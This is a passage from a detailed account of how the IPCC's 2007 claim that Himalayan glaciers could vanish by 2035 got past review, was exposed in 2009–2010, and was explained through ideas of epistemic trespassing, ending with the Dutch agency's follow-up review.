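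Poh Poh Wong, of the National University of Singapore, questioned the statement that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others. He asked for rates of retreat from the Alps or the Arctic, so that readers could see whether it was true. The authors replied that they had revised the section. The statement remained in the published chapter, with a reference to a table that lists only Himalayan glaciers.

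In its review comments, the Japanese government asked what level of likelihood the authors meant when they called the disappearance of the glaciers very likely. They replied that they had made appropriate revisions. They could have answered from their own executive summary, where they gave only medium confidence to the much weaker statement that warming would make Himalayan glaciers recede faster. Nobody seems to have compared the two passages, which were on pages 3 and 46 of the draft.

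The table shows what two rounds of review did to the section.

| | First draft, 2005 | Second draft, 2006 | Published, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaciers gone by 2035 | likelihood "very high" | same | same |
| Pace of decay | "rapid, catastrophic rates" | same | sentence deleted |
| Area down to 100,000 km² by 2035 | "will" shrink | same | "will likely" shrink |
| Source for the prediction | none | none | WWF, 2005 |
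| Rivers of northern India turning seasonal | question | forecast | softer forecast |

The added "likely" may be all that came of Japan's comment. It left the paragraph with two levels of probability for two incompatible outcomes.

Reviewers also missed simpler errors. The IPCC's errata later changed three more statements in the section's opening paragraph, including the figure of 12,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water, which became "several thousand". All three statements had appeared in both drafts, and no expert had queried them in either round.

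The authors were volunteers who had to answer about 1,550 comments and shorten their chapter by nine pages. Many of their replies are stock phrases. "Appropriate editing made" appears on page after page of the second file, as "Modify the text" does in the first. They gave four consecutive comments the same answer, that they had been able to find only one reference. Three of these comments were about missing references, but the fourth was a request to delete a paragraph.

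### How the WWF reference got into the text

Hanson made two of the twelve comments on the glacier section. She noted that there were only three references in the last six pages, and "only one reference in this whole section". The authors answered both times that they had added more. The published chapter cites "WWF, 2005" after the prediction.

The reference therefore appeared at least nine months after the claim did. The authors had the sentences by the autumn of 2005 but still gave no source for them in the draft sent out in 2006. The citation does not show where they found the claim, and its timing fits the evidence that the wording came from Down To Earth. Most likely, somebody looked for a publication to support a sentence already on the page and found the WWF report, which contains the date.

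But the authors put the reference after the sentence about the shrinking area. Anyone who checked that sentence against the WWF report would have found nothing to support it.

Hanson was right that the section needed references, but the authors could satisfy her by adding some, without finding out whether the claim was true. The published version looked better supported than the drafts had, so a reader in 2007 had less reason to doubt it than Hanson had in 2006. If she had asked where the authors got the date, they would have had to name the magazine or admit that they didn't know.

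Once the Asia chapter team cited the WWF report, the IPCC's grey literature rule required them to judge its quality. Both review rounds were already over, so reviewers could not help, and none of them had been shown the source that the IPCC would later have to answer for.

### Why the claim left the summary and stayed in the chapter

Half of the claim nearly reached the most widely read part of the volume. The second draft of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2006) had a box with six points on Asia, including one that Himalayan glaciers could shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres "by the 2030s" if warming continued at its current rate. The point cited section 10.6.2 but left out the prediction that the glaciers would disappear, so the contradiction that Saltz spotted was not visible there. The draft of the longer Technical Summary had the same sentence, and Dialogue Earth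 carried a press report quoting it before the volume was published.

Readers of the draft summary could compare the Himalayan claim with a projection lower on the same page that the larger glaciers of the Alps would lose between 30 and 70 percent of their volume by 2050. Under the claim, the much higher Himalayas would lose 80 percent of their glacier area up to two decades sooner.

India, the country with the most at stake, asked the authors to give a source for the Himalayan statement or delete it. No other comment in the review challenged the claim as directly. Other reviewers wanted more emphasis on the subject. In the experts' comments on the summary, a separate file of the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006), Michael MacCracken of the Climate Institute in Washington asked the authors to change "could" to "are likely to" and to explain what the loss would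 mean for rivers. He made the same change to sentences about malaria and mangroves, so he was probably revising the language of uncertainty and taking the figures on trust. Finland's government wanted the summary to mention how melting mountain glaciers affect people and ecosystems, and in support it cited page 46 of the Asia chapter, which contains the 2035 claim.

The final draft of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* no longer gives the date or either area. It states that melting glaciers in the Himalayas are virtually certain to increase flooding and rock avalanches and to disrupt water supplies. For this it cites sections 10.2 and 10.4 of the Asia chapter instead of the case study.

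The replies to governments suggest that the figures were removed to make the summary shorter and easier to follow, not because anyone had found them unreliable. Governments had complained that the summary was too technical and hard to follow, and the United States had asked for fewer "mini-examples and 'factoids'". The authors removed the boxes and cut each region to between eight and ten lines. They explained this in the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006), pasting the same sentence next to dozens of comments on the box about water, ecosystems and food. All six points on Asia lost their figures. The estimate that 30 percent of Asia's coral reefs would die within 30 years was removed along with the glacier claim. India's objection may have made the decision easier, but the glacier sentence would probably have been removed without it.

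Nobody edited the chapter the way the summary was edited. The chapter's authors had a page limit to meet, but they had decided a year earlier to keep the case studies. India's demand was about the summary, and the summary's writers dealt with it by deleting the sentence there. Comments on the chapter were in other files, and the closest any came to India's demand was Hanson's request for more references. The statement could therefore stay in the chapter even though it had been challenged in the summary.

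The Independent later defended the IPCC by writing that the claim was not in the summary and so was not one of its central arguments. This is true of the published version. The claim's absence from the summary also meant that government delegates, including India's, never had to agree on the sentence in a line-by-line review.

### Working Group I and Kaser's warning

While the Asia team was revising its chapter, glaciologists in Working Group I were writing one on snow and ice. They reported that glaciers in the high mountains of Asia had generally shrunk, at varying rates, but that several in the central Karakoram had advanced or thickened. For the Karakoram glaciers they cited Hewitt's 2005 paper, which Fowler had recommended but the Asia authors had been unable to get. They gave no date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. If the Asia authors had asked them for a copy of the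 paper, the 2035 date would very likely have come up.

Both groups knew how the work was divided. The support unit had told the Asia authors that their chapter contained too much about climate, which would be "more appropriate in WGI". When Sweden asked for a discussion of how to tell man-made effects from natural variation, the summary's writing team replied that this was Working Group I's job. But the support unit was concerned about length, and it asked the Asia authors to shorten the material without asking them to have Working Group I check what was left. No one who wrote the ice chapter commented on the glacier section.

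Checks between the working groups did take place elsewhere in the volume. Andrew Watkinson, a review editor for Chapter 1, on changes already observed in nature, singled out the chapter's cross-referencing with Working Group I to ensure consistency in his sign-off letter (in IPCC 2008). Chapter 1 depended on the physical science throughout, so its authors had an obvious reason to do this, whereas the Asia chapter spent barely more than a page on glaciers.

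Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck and a lead author of the ice chapter, told reporters in 2010 that he had alerted colleagues to the mistake in late 2006, some months before publication. He called the 2035 date "as wrong as can be wrong" and said that losing the glaciers by then would take two or three times the highest expected rate of warming.

If Kaser's memory of the date is right, his warning came very late. Expert comments had closed in July, and the Asia authors had to return their completed replies by 8 December. He also seems to have sent it outside the review, since his name is on none of the glacier section's comments from either round. The procedures required authors to answer every comment submitted for review, including a request to remove the word "the", but not private messages. No one had to record what happened to a specialist's warning that the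 whole prediction was impossible, and people later disputed whether it reached those who could have changed the text.

### The review editors' approval

The Asia chapter's two review editors, Daniel Murdiyarso of Indonesia and Shuzo Nishioka of Japan, were the last people who might have intervened. The support unit had advised the authors to contact them as early as August 2006. It wanted the file of comments and replies back only when it was "completed to the satisfaction of the Review Editors".

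The review file alone was enough to show the two review editors that something was wrong with the paragraph, even if they could not be expected to know how fast Himalayan ice melts. In the archived file, a reviewer points out a contradiction, and the authors reply that they had missed it. A few lines further down, they put off reading the papers that another reviewer said contradicted their text. By their own account, the authors had not finished dealing with either comment, and a review editor could have insisted that they do so before the chapter went to the printer.

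## 2007 to January 2010: how the error was found and withdrawn

The IPCC published the Asia chapter in 2007, and for more than two years glaciologists seem to have said nothing in public about its 2035 claim. At least two of them knew about it, since Kaser had warned colleagues before publication and Hasnain, by his own account, noticed the date and did not challenge it. Most of the others had probably never seen the page.

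### Who read the chapter and who repeated the date

Physical scientists who consult an IPCC report mostly read Working Group I's volume, as the climate scientists behind the blog RealClimate admitted on 19 January 2010. They added that they had not heard of the 2035 claim until December 2009. An interviewee in *IPCC investigates their own glacier forecast*, a news story also from January 2010, said that glaciologists had found work on the first volume "much more attractive" and had missed the mistake in the second.

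Specialists who read only the summaries would not have seen the date either. Guy Midgley, a South African scientist on the panel, told the Mail & Guardian that summaries go through an extra plenary review, and he thought the statement could hardly have survived it. The writers had cut the statement for length before the delegates met, so there is no way to know whether he was right.

People who came across the date had little to compare it with, and a journalist or official who wanted a date would have found no other. Kargel and colleagues wrote that "we don't know how long the ice will last" even for Khumbu, a glacier whose thickness and thinning had been measured.

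Accounts differ on how widely the press used the date. Rosenthal (2010), in *U.N. Panel's Glacier Warning Is Criticized as Exaggerated*, called it "much quoted". Resilience's *Journalists examine teapot tempests as real glaciers melt* argued that none of the major newspapers had thought the claim worth mentioning. RealClimate searched Google News and found interest mainly in the Indian press, which may explain the difference. But the Guardian's Randeep Ramesh (2009), in *Pachauri Slams India's Glaciers Report*, repeated the date as an IPCC warning in a story about a paper that disputed the danger.

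Scientific bodies also gave similar dates. A RealClimate reader quoted a sentence from a NASA web page, that glaciers in regions such as the Himalayas "may disappear altogether" by 2030, and complained that NASA had since removed it without comment. Because the year differs from the IPCC's 2035, NASA may have had another source. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had also repeated the 2035 claim, in good faith according to Cogley and his co-authors.

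The clearest official example comes from India's parliament. On 9 December 2009, two members asked whether the glaciers would disappear by 2035, as the IPCC had reported. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, repeated the IPCC's prediction almost in full, according to *Melting of Himalayan Glaciers* (2009), the record of his answer in the lower house, the Lok Sabha. He attributed the prediction to the IPCC and described the retreat as part of a natural cycle, so he was hardly endorsing it. But his answer doesn't mention that the BBC had reported four days earlier that the date was wrong. It also uses the phrase "getting warmer", as Chettri's 1999 article does, while the IPCC wrote "warming", so his officials may have copied the sentence from somewhere other than the chapter.

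### Raina's paper and Pachauri's reply

A month before that answer, Jairam Ramesh had released a discussion paper he had personally requested from V. K. Raina, a retired deputy director general of the Geological Survey of India. In *Himalayan Glaciers*, Raina (2009) agreed that nearly all the glaciers had been retreating since observations began in the 19th century, but considered the rate neither abnormal nor alarming. He wrote that the front of the Gangotri glacier had been "practically at a standstill" between September 2007 and June 2009.

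Raina's paper does not mention the 2035 error, as The Times (2010) pointed out. He was arguing against other forecasts, such as one that the Siachen glacier would be gone in 50 years. But he rejected the 2035 date in Outlook India's *Frost Bites*.

Pachauri told the Guardian that the minister had made "an extremely arrogant statement". He dismissed Raina's paper because it was not peer reviewed, had few citations and came from a man who had "retired years ago". He also called it "voodoo science". The climate blog Hot Topic later clarified that he meant the paper, not the discovery of the 2035 error.

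Pachauri was right that the ministry's paper had not been peer reviewed, but neither had the source for the IPCC's own date. The ministry had issued the paper to start a debate and stated that it did not necessarily endorse the contents. Pachauri was also judging outside his field, since his doctorates were in industrial engineering and economics, as another reader noted at RealClimate. He presumably deferred to the experts who had written the Asia chapter, none of whom was a glaciologist.

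Raina's paper also had serious problems. One of its tables shows that 466 glaciers in three Indian river basins lost 21 percent of their area and 31 percent of their volume between 1962 and 2001–04. Raina blamed some of the reported retreat on the 1962 maps, which relied on aerial photographs taken in winter, when snow hides the glacier fronts. But he also reported that every glacier whose mass scientists had tracked in the last three decades of the twentieth century had lost ice overall.

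His most contested argument was that today's glaciers may be responding to the climate of thousands of years ago. He estimated how long ice takes to travel from the top of a glacier to its snout, and treated the result as the time the glacier needs to react to a change in climate. On Siachen, which is 74 kilometres long, the ice would take some 15,000 years at about 5 metres a year, the speed Kargel and colleagues inferred from his figures.

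Kargel and colleagues objected to both steps. Similar glaciers in the region typically flow 2 to 20 times faster, and Kargel's group could not tell where Raina's speed came from. He may have used the speed of the sluggish lower end for the whole glacier, because elsewhere in the paper he gives one to three centimetres a day for the lower reaches, or about 4 to 11 metres a year. Raina's more basic mistake was to equate travel time with response time. A glacier can start to thin or retreat long before ice from the top reaches the bottom. Glaciologists usually estimate the response time by dividing the ice thickness by the yearly melt near the snout, which gives several decades to a century or two for very large mountain glaciers. Kargel, Cogley and colleagues (2011), in *Himalayan Glaciers*, later called Raina's idea and the 2035 date "equally incorrect".

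They accepted some of his observations, including the slowing of Gangotri's retreat, but that glacier had been thinning during the slowdown. Across the Himalayas and the Karakoram, published measurements showed glaciers losing mass at about the global average rate, and faster after 1995 than before. Kulkarni and Karyakarte (2014), in *Observed changes in Himalayan glaciers*, found that most were retreating, by between a few metres and almost 61 metres a year. Raina was right that the glaciers would not vanish within a generation, but that did not make their retreat normal or unrelated to warming.

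### November and December 2009: the glaciologists respond

Science ran a news story on Raina's paper on 13 November, and *After climategate glaciergate* quotes parts of it. Jack Shroder, a specialist in Himalayan glaciers at the University of Nebraska, said that the IPCC had got the region "horribly wrong" by jumping to conclusions from too little data. But Hasnain accused the Indian government of an "ostrichlike attitude in the face of impending apocalypse".

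Glaciologists discussed the claim on Cryolist, an email list for their field. *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly* (Kargel 2010) refers to a series of posts there that documented why the IPCC's paragraph needed correcting. Kargel, Cogley, Kaser and Cornelis van der Veen then wrote to *Science* in reply to its story on Raina.

The BBC reported the error on 5 December in *Himalayan glaciers melting deadline 'a mistake'* (Bagla, 2009). The story quoted a joint statement by glaciologists that ends in nearly the same words as the letter, which Science published six weeks later. Michael Zemp of the World Glacier Monitoring Service told Bagla that he knew of no study in which the Himalayan glaciers vanished completely this century. Lal denied that the chapter had its facts wrong but admitted that it relied on unpublished documents. Asked how the error could have happened, Pachauri replied, "I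 don't have anything to add on glaciers." The story also repeated another faulty figure from the same IPCC section, the 12,000 cubic kilometres of water.

Kargel was due to appear as a guest at a 14 December NASA press conference on soot and Himalayan ice. He and his colleagues feared that the event would reinforce errors about the glaciers, so they prepared slides to prevent this, rebutting the 2035 date and Raina's response times in turn.

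Cogley had told the BBC that the IPCC's authors "misread 2350 as 2035". On 22 December John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, pointed out on his blog that Chettri's article already had the wrong year. He also quoted more of Kotlyakov's paper, in which the Himalayas are among the few places where glaciers would survive beyond 2350.

Nielsen-Gammon remarked that the media had largely ignored the BBC's story amid coverage of the Copenhagen climate summit and of emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia.

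### January 2010: the claim falls within days

Pearce returned to the subject in New Scientist in January. Lal told the magazine that he "outright rejected" the notion that the IPCC was wrong, according to Oneindia (2010), which incorrectly called him a glaciologist.

On 17 January, the Sunday Times published the story that forced the issue. In *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning*, Leake and Hastings (2010) wrote that the IPCC was likely to retract the claim, which they traced to New Scientist. They presented the claim as central to the 2007 report, a description that RealClimate and The Independent disputed. Newspapers around the world now took up the glaciological case against the claim, which had not changed since early December.

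The next day Jairam Ramesh, who had read the claim into the parliamentary record in December, said it was "not based on an iota of scientific evidence". He added that the glaciers were receding at a rate that caused great concern, according to Vaughan (2010). Vaughan also reported that the IPCC had begun a review. On 19 January the IPCC's vice-chair, Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, told BBC News (2010) that the date was an error.

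Science put the glaciologists' letter online on 20 January and printed it nine days later. In it, the glaciologists called the claim "wrong" and contrary to what is known about glaciers and climate. They also rejected Raina's response times and blamed the errors on a failure to respect peer review.

### What the IPCC conceded and what it upheld

The IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs issued a statement the same day, shorter and more guarded than the letter. They conceded that one paragraph "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the Himalayan glaciers were receding and when they would disappear. They said they regretted that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence.

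The statement neither gives the year nor calls it wrong, although van Ypersele had called it wrong the day before. A footnote identifies the passage as the second paragraph of section 10.6.2, with part of it repeated in the Technical Summary. This contradicts Skeptical Science, which later told readers that the claim had not been in the Technical Summary.

Before conceding any error, the leaders quoted a passage from the Synthesis Report and called it "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". The passage projects that glaciers and snow cover will shrink faster this century, reducing the water supply in regions fed by meltwater from major mountain ranges, where more than a sixth of the world's people live.

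Kargel and colleagues would have agreed about the ice, but they were more sceptical about the water and had criticised NASA for exaggerating how much people depend on glaciers. By their estimate, the yearly shrinkage of the Himalayan glaciers supplied only about 1.2 percent of the combined flow of the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra, though it supplied a much larger share in dry valleys close to the ice. The estimate doesn't refute the Synthesis Report, which also covered seasonal snow and the timing of river flows. Still, specialists wanted to qualify other statements about Himalayan ice besides the 2035 claim.

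In *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, Raloff took the statement as an admission of error. Kargel called it a retraction and told fellow glaciologists that he and his co-authors were satisfied.

### No way to report an error

The IPCC had detailed rules for handling comments on a draft but no set way to receive or act on a report of an error in a published volume. Reviewers in 2006 could count on a written reply, even if it was a poor one, but three years later Cogley and his colleagues had to report the error through an email list, a journal's letters page and the press.

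The Times reported that Pachauri later said the error "never came to my attention before the Copenhagen summit" and had not been public. But Bagla said he had asked Pachauri about it in November, and Bagla's BBC story appeared two days before the summit opened. Under a proper procedure, someone else would have been responsible for logging the complaint and sending it to a glaciologist, whether or not the chair remembered a reporter's question.

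It was also unclear what form a correction should take. RealClimate's scientists, who knew the IPCC well, could suggest only that "perhaps" the volume needed "some kind of corrigendum". The statement of 20 January announced no corrigendum or new wording for the paragraph, and it did not mention adding a warning to the online chapter, where new readers could still find the date. The IPCC did not adopt a protocol for handling errors until later.

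## Early 2010: the dispute over why it happened

In its statement of 20 January 2010, the IPCC regretted that the Asia chapter's authors had not followed its procedures properly, but it did not explain why. That year, scientists and journalists offered four explanations: the authors knew too little about glaciers, they trusted the wrong source, they were rushed and careless, or they wanted to alarm politicians. More than one can be true, and Murari Lal, the coordinating lead author who answered most of the press questions, gave two of them. The archived drafts and review comments provide a way to test all four.

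### Authors who did not know the field

Two days before the IPCC's statement, Kaser told Hood that the regional experts in charge of the chapter had shown "a kind of amateurism". He said they might have been good hydrologists or botanists, but they knew nothing about glaciology.

Several lead authors from Working Group I said much the same to the Guardian, on condition of anonymity, in a story that Common Dreams (2010) republished on 9 February. One blamed "social and biological scientists" in Working Group II and said that any glaciologist would have questioned the number. Another said that the Asia authors should have cited Working Group I's assessment of glaciers. A third suggested moving Working Groups II and III to another part of the United Nations or to a different organisation.

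These scientists had an interest in blaming other disciplines, since they felt the error had unfairly damaged their own volume's reputation. They also described the team inaccurately, since it included a climate modeller and two specialists in river deltas. Kaser's version is more plausible, because the team lacked expertise in glaciology specifically.

Ignorance of glaciers explains why nobody on the team questioned 2035 when someone first put it in the draft. It explains much less about the section's other errors, because nobody needs glaciology to spot the contradiction between the paragraph's two predictions or the faulty division in the table. The team also had better information than its replies suggest. The team told Hayley Fowler that it could not get the papers she recommended. But Banerjee and Collins, in their analysis for Yale Climate Connections, point out that another section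 of the same chapter cites at least one of her suggested papers on expanding glaciers, so somebody on the team evidently knew of it.

### Trust in a glaciologist's word

Lal agreed with Kaser about the team's expertise but drew a different conclusion. In Science News' *Indian climatologist disputes charges over Himalayan projection*, he told Janet Raloff by email that none of the authors were glaciologists, so they had "entirely trusted" the WWF report and the works it cited. He said those works included projections by a renowned Indian glaciologist, evidently Hasnain. By this account, the authors were right to rely on a specialist, and the fault was his.

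The drafts do not support the part about WWF, since the authors added that reference only after the reviewers had finished. Banerjee and Collins speculate that one author pasted in the text from Down To Earth, perhaps as working notes never meant for publication, and that a colleague later added the reference. In that case, Lal may have sincerely believed that the team had started from the WWF report.

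Lal could still be right that the authors deferred to a glaciologist, even if he named the wrong document. A reader who knew nothing about glaciers would have found more apparent expert support in Chettri's article than in the WWF report. But because the IPCC text did not name the experts, reviewers could not see whom the authors were trusting or ask whether those people had made the claim.

Lal also maintained that the team had not violated the IPCC's procedures "in any manner". He told Grist that authors could cite grey literature "provided that it looked to us to be good science". The IPCC's rule on grey literature required more than a source that looked good to people outside the field.

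He also told Raloff that 2035 was a projection the chapter had reported, not its own prediction, because IPCC authors may not make predictions. The published paragraph does not attribute the date to anyone, so readers could hardly have known this.

### Haste and inattention

Lal also blamed a lack of time. He told Raloff that the IPCC should not let deadlines override quality assurance, and that the questionable numbers "must have skipped our attention". The latter remark is hard to reconcile with his statement about trust, because authors who deliberately rely on a source have noticed what it contains. Perhaps he meant that they accepted the figures early and never looked at them again.

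Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University who chaired the InterAcademy Council's review, took a similar view that August. "It came from just not paying close enough attention," he said, according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*. He thought the number of comments had overwhelmed the authors, since reviewers sent more than 90,000 on drafts of the 2007 report.

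That total covers all the volumes, and only 16 of the second-round comments were about the glacier section. Banerjee and Collins compared the replies with the published text. In eight replies the authors said they had revised the text. In five of those cases they had changed nothing, and in another they had fixed one problem and left a second. People who report changes they have not made are probably filling in a form without checking the text. A lack of expertise in glaciology would not cause that, and authors who had considered the objections and decided to keep the date would presumably have given reasons.

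Haste is a weaker explanation for how the claim got into the chapter, because the claim was already in the 2005 draft and the authors then had more than a year to reconsider it. A glaciologist would also have seen within seconds that the date was wrong, so even a rushed team that included one would probably have caught the error.

### The allegation of advocacy

On 24 January the Mail on Sunday published a more damaging explanation. Rose (2010) wrote in *Glacier scientist* that Lal had admitted including the claim "purely to put political pressure on world leaders" and had known it did not rest on peer-reviewed research.

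The words that Rose put in quotation marks are milder. Lal says the authors thought that highlighting the matter would influence politicians and encourage them to act. Even if Rose quoted him accurately, this does not show that Lal thought the date was wrong, since a person could say the same about a claim they believed. Admitting the lack of peer review was not much of a confession either, because the IPCC's rules allowed sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and Lal had told the BBC in December that the chapter relied on unpublished documents.

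Lal denied saying it. Raloff had repeated the allegation on the day it appeared, in Science News' *IPCC's Himalayan glacier 'mistake' not an accident*, writing that such conduct, if confirmed, would be a "hanging offense". When she reached Lal two days later, he told her that he had never said those words. He also denied the allegation to Grist by telephone. Raloff concluded that she did not know what Lal had told Rose or whether Rose had reported it accurately, and the dispute remains unresolved.

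Rose's article contains at least two errors. He described Lal as a glaciologist, and he blamed WWF for the false rate of retreat at the Pindari glacier, although WWF had given the correct rate. These errors are a reason to be wary of the article, but they don't settle what Lal said. Raloff's first piece wrongly said that the IPCC prohibited its authors from relying on grey literature. Grist, which openly sided with Lal, had also believed this until two IPCC scientists explained the rule.

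The review file contains some evidence that the authors wanted to impress policymakers, such as their defence of the case studies and the support unit's request for numbers. But they deleted the paragraph's most alarming sentence as soon as Saltz asked. They also did not use the Nature paper that Fowler recommended, which warned that parts of the region would probably run out of water in the dry season if warming and melting continued for several more decades. Authors trying to frighten politicians would surely have wanted a peer-reviewed warning like that. A wish to be useful may have made a precise date attractive, but nothing in the file suggests the authors knew it was false.

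In his defence, Lal told Grist that he never saw any challenges to the glacier data, but the file shows that reviewers had challenged the data and his team had replied in writing. Another author may have written the replies. If so, Lal, a coordinating lead author, did not know how his own team had answered objections to the section, which is more evidence of inattention.

### Whether the authors trespassed

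Kaser was describing something close to what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. But the Asia authors repeated a date that a magazine had attributed to glaciologists, and there is little sign that they had their own opinion about it. Linus Pauling, by contrast, backed his own opinion against that of medical researchers.

A medical example is closer to their situation. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article about a Canadian breast screening trial, applies Ballantyne's term to the national task force that writes screening guidelines. Kidney specialists chaired its breast screening panel in 2011 and 2018, and the teams included no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. Specialists could contribute mainly by filling in an emailed form. In the Asia chapter, too, outsiders did the writing and specialists could at most send comments. But a guideline panel exists to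 weigh evidence and reach its own verdict, whereas the Asia authors seem to have weighed hardly any evidence about glaciers.

But they did have to decide whom to believe. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that non-experts who try to work out which expert to trust are doing something very like trespassing. Philosophers, starting with Alvin Goldman, have proposed tests that a novice can use, such as whether other experts agree, whether the expert has a financial interest, and how well the expert's past predictions turned out. Levy objects that applying these tests well takes expertise. For example, agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are sufficiently independent, and an outsider can rarely tell whether they are. The publications that had carried the 2035 date by 2005 may have looked like several independent sources, but all of them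 relied on Hasnain, or on what someone said he had written.

Levy thinks that in practice people extend their existing trust in certain institutions to new people and claims. He is mostly concerned with public disputes in which experts contradict each other, but the Asia authors had an easier choice. They already belonged to an institution with its own team of glaciologists, so they didn't need to judge Hasnain's reputation for themselves.

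Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders to a field almost always lack a sense of how and to whom to defer, because people acquire it through long experience in the field. Someone with that experience would have known that a remark attributed to one glaciologist about an unpublished study did not represent glaciologists' general view.

The authors also made a judgement about probability when they took the words "very high" from a magazine, where they had no defined meaning, and printed them in a volume that used numerical scales. Banerjee and Collins argue that "likelihood … is very high" is not one of the IPCC's defined terms, and they criticise the Sunday Times for reading it as more than 90 percent. They may be right, but if reporters misread the phrase, officials could easily have misread it too.

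After the second review, the authors added the word "likely" to the sentence about area. The word stands for a defined probability, and neither Kotlyakov nor Chettri had given one. The authors thus judged a question about glaciers that they were not competent to answer. This is the clearest case of trespassing in the paragraph, although they probably added the word out of caution.

### Not knowing, not realising and not asking

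The word "trespassing" can blur the difference between three failures. The authors lacked the knowledge that would have made 2035 look absurd, did not realise how much that gap mattered, and did not ask colleagues who could have told them.

The lack of knowledge is the easiest failing to forgive, since any team that covers a whole continent will have gaps. Saltz, who worked at a desert research institute, showed that catching the mistake did not require that knowledge. Ballantyne allows for this in a note on Socrates, who exposed the supposedly wise men of Athens by drawing out contradictions in what they said. He writes that recognising an inconsistency may not require any trespassing. Banerjee and Collins, who later made the best case that the magazine was the source, were not glaciologists either. Banerjee was a master's student at Yale's forestry school, and Collins was partway through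 a law degree.

Ballantyne draws on research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who are ignorant of a subject tend not to realise that they are. This only partly describes the Asia team. Lal said that they had relied on WWF because they were not glaciologists, so they knew they lacked expertise. But they seem not to have realised that they also needed to know about glaciers to assess a source on them.

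Ballantyne's advice would probably not have helped, because he tells people who recognise that they are trespassing to lower their confidence. Authors who think they are only reporting an expert's finding will assume that he means somebody else. DiPaolo's *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) makes the related criticism that a good account must explain what is wrong with trespassing even when the trespassers do not acknowledge that they are doing it.

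The failure to ask best explains why the claim survived, since one message to Working Group I could have made up for the other two. But the Asia authors were not the only people who failed to get in touch. Glaciologists had concentrated on the first volume, as Kaser acknowledged, and one of the Guardian's anonymous scientists said that Working Group I's authors had no time to check the other group's drafts while finishing their own.

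Scientists outside the IPCC kept quiet too. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Indian scientists had debunked a similar claim in response to a parliamentary inquiry but had not told the press. Rajinder Ganjoo, then director of the Institute of Himalayan Glaciology at the University of Jammu, said they had perhaps thought it unimportant or seen the IPCC as "a big dinosaur". Calling the episode trespassing blames only the people who strayed into glaciology, but glaciologists could also have contacted them.

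### When experts may cross into another field

Ballantyne has no objection to experts investigating a question beyond their competence, as long as they don't hold confident opinions about it. Those who want to be confident can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed that free will was an illusion. Or they can confine themselves to a narrower question that their own field can answer.

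He also mentions conditional claims, in which an expert says what would follow if a finding from another field is true. These would have suited Working Group II very well. The Asia authors could have written that if the glaciers shrank as Working Group I expected, the rivers they feed would change in certain ways. This would have used their knowledge of watersheds and left predictions about the ice to glaciologists.

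Ballantyne compares working with a colleague from the other field to having a right of way across someone's land. If the colleague tests an outsider's answer and thinks it sounds right, the outsider has more reason to believe it. But he admits that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague is representative of the field. In the Himalayan case, an author who consulted only Hasnain or only Raina would have been badly misled. The Asia authors would have been safer asking the ice chapter's team, whose members had to agree on a text and defend it in review.

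Other philosophers think Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who work outside their own fields. They argue that fields overlap and that a specialist may know enough about a neighbouring field to correct a mistake in it. They would look at how competent a person is on the particular question. For instance, a hydrologist who works on Himalayan rivers might well notice that a figure for the area of the ice was fifteen times too large.

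*Friend or Foe?* (2024) goes further, arguing that trespassing is now virtually inevitable and that some significant discoveries depended on it. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides who is a trespasser. He argues that expert communities largely certify their own members, and that all the members can be wrong together. He also cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group proposed more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.

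These replies make a good case for outsiders as critics and sources of new ideas, and Saltz was a useful outsider of this kind. They are a weaker defence of the Asia authors, whose job was to report what the research supported rather than to propose new ideas. Smith's worry about experts certifying themselves also has little force here, because glaciologists can measure how thick the ice is and how fast it is thinning, and anyone can divide the thickness by the thinning rate to estimate how long the ice will last.

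Experts who speak in an official role may have to meet a stricter standard. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses in court must avoid trespassing altogether, and that saying they are not speaking as experts is not enough. IPCC lead authors are in a similar position, because governments accept their chapters largely because of their expertise. A witness can decline to answer a question, whereas the Asia authors had to follow an outline that governments had approved. But they could have written about the glaciers without giving a date for their disappearance, as Working Group I did.

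## 2010: the Dutch review and the InterAcademy Council review

Early in 2010, a second error surfaced in the volume that contained the Himalayan claim, whose chapter on Europe put 55 percent of the Netherlands below sea level. Dutch politicians wanted to know whether they could trust the rest of the volume. Parliament asked for an investigation, and the environment minister, Jacqueline Cramer, assigned it to a government research agency, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which published *Assessing an IPCC assessment* in July 2010.

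The agency was an awkward choice, because its own staff had supplied the 55 percent figure. It had also hosted Working Group III's support unit, and its researchers had helped write IPCC reports. To guard against bias, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work.

### Tracing 32 statements to their sources

The 2007 report runs to almost 3,000 pages, too many for the agency to check, so its analysts started with a table of projected regional impacts in the Synthesis Report's summary. The table has four statements for each of eight regions. The analysts traced each of these 32 statements through the longer summaries to the regional chapter, and from there to the publications the chapter cited. In some cases they also looked up the sources of those publications.

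The Dutch reviewers were policy analysts, not specialists in climate impacts, and they did not look for research that the IPCC's authors had missed. Their method could catch a statement that had changed between the chapters and the summary, or one with no traceable origin, but it was much less likely to catch a statement that accurately repeated a bad study.

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency separated errors, which needed correcting, from what it called comments, which were criticisms that the IPCC's authors did not always accept. Some errors, such as the 55 percent figure, needed only new wording. The 2035 claim was more serious because the IPCC would have to assess the question again. The agency sorted comments into seven categories, including generalising from too few cases, relying on a source that nobody could find, and adding material after the last review.

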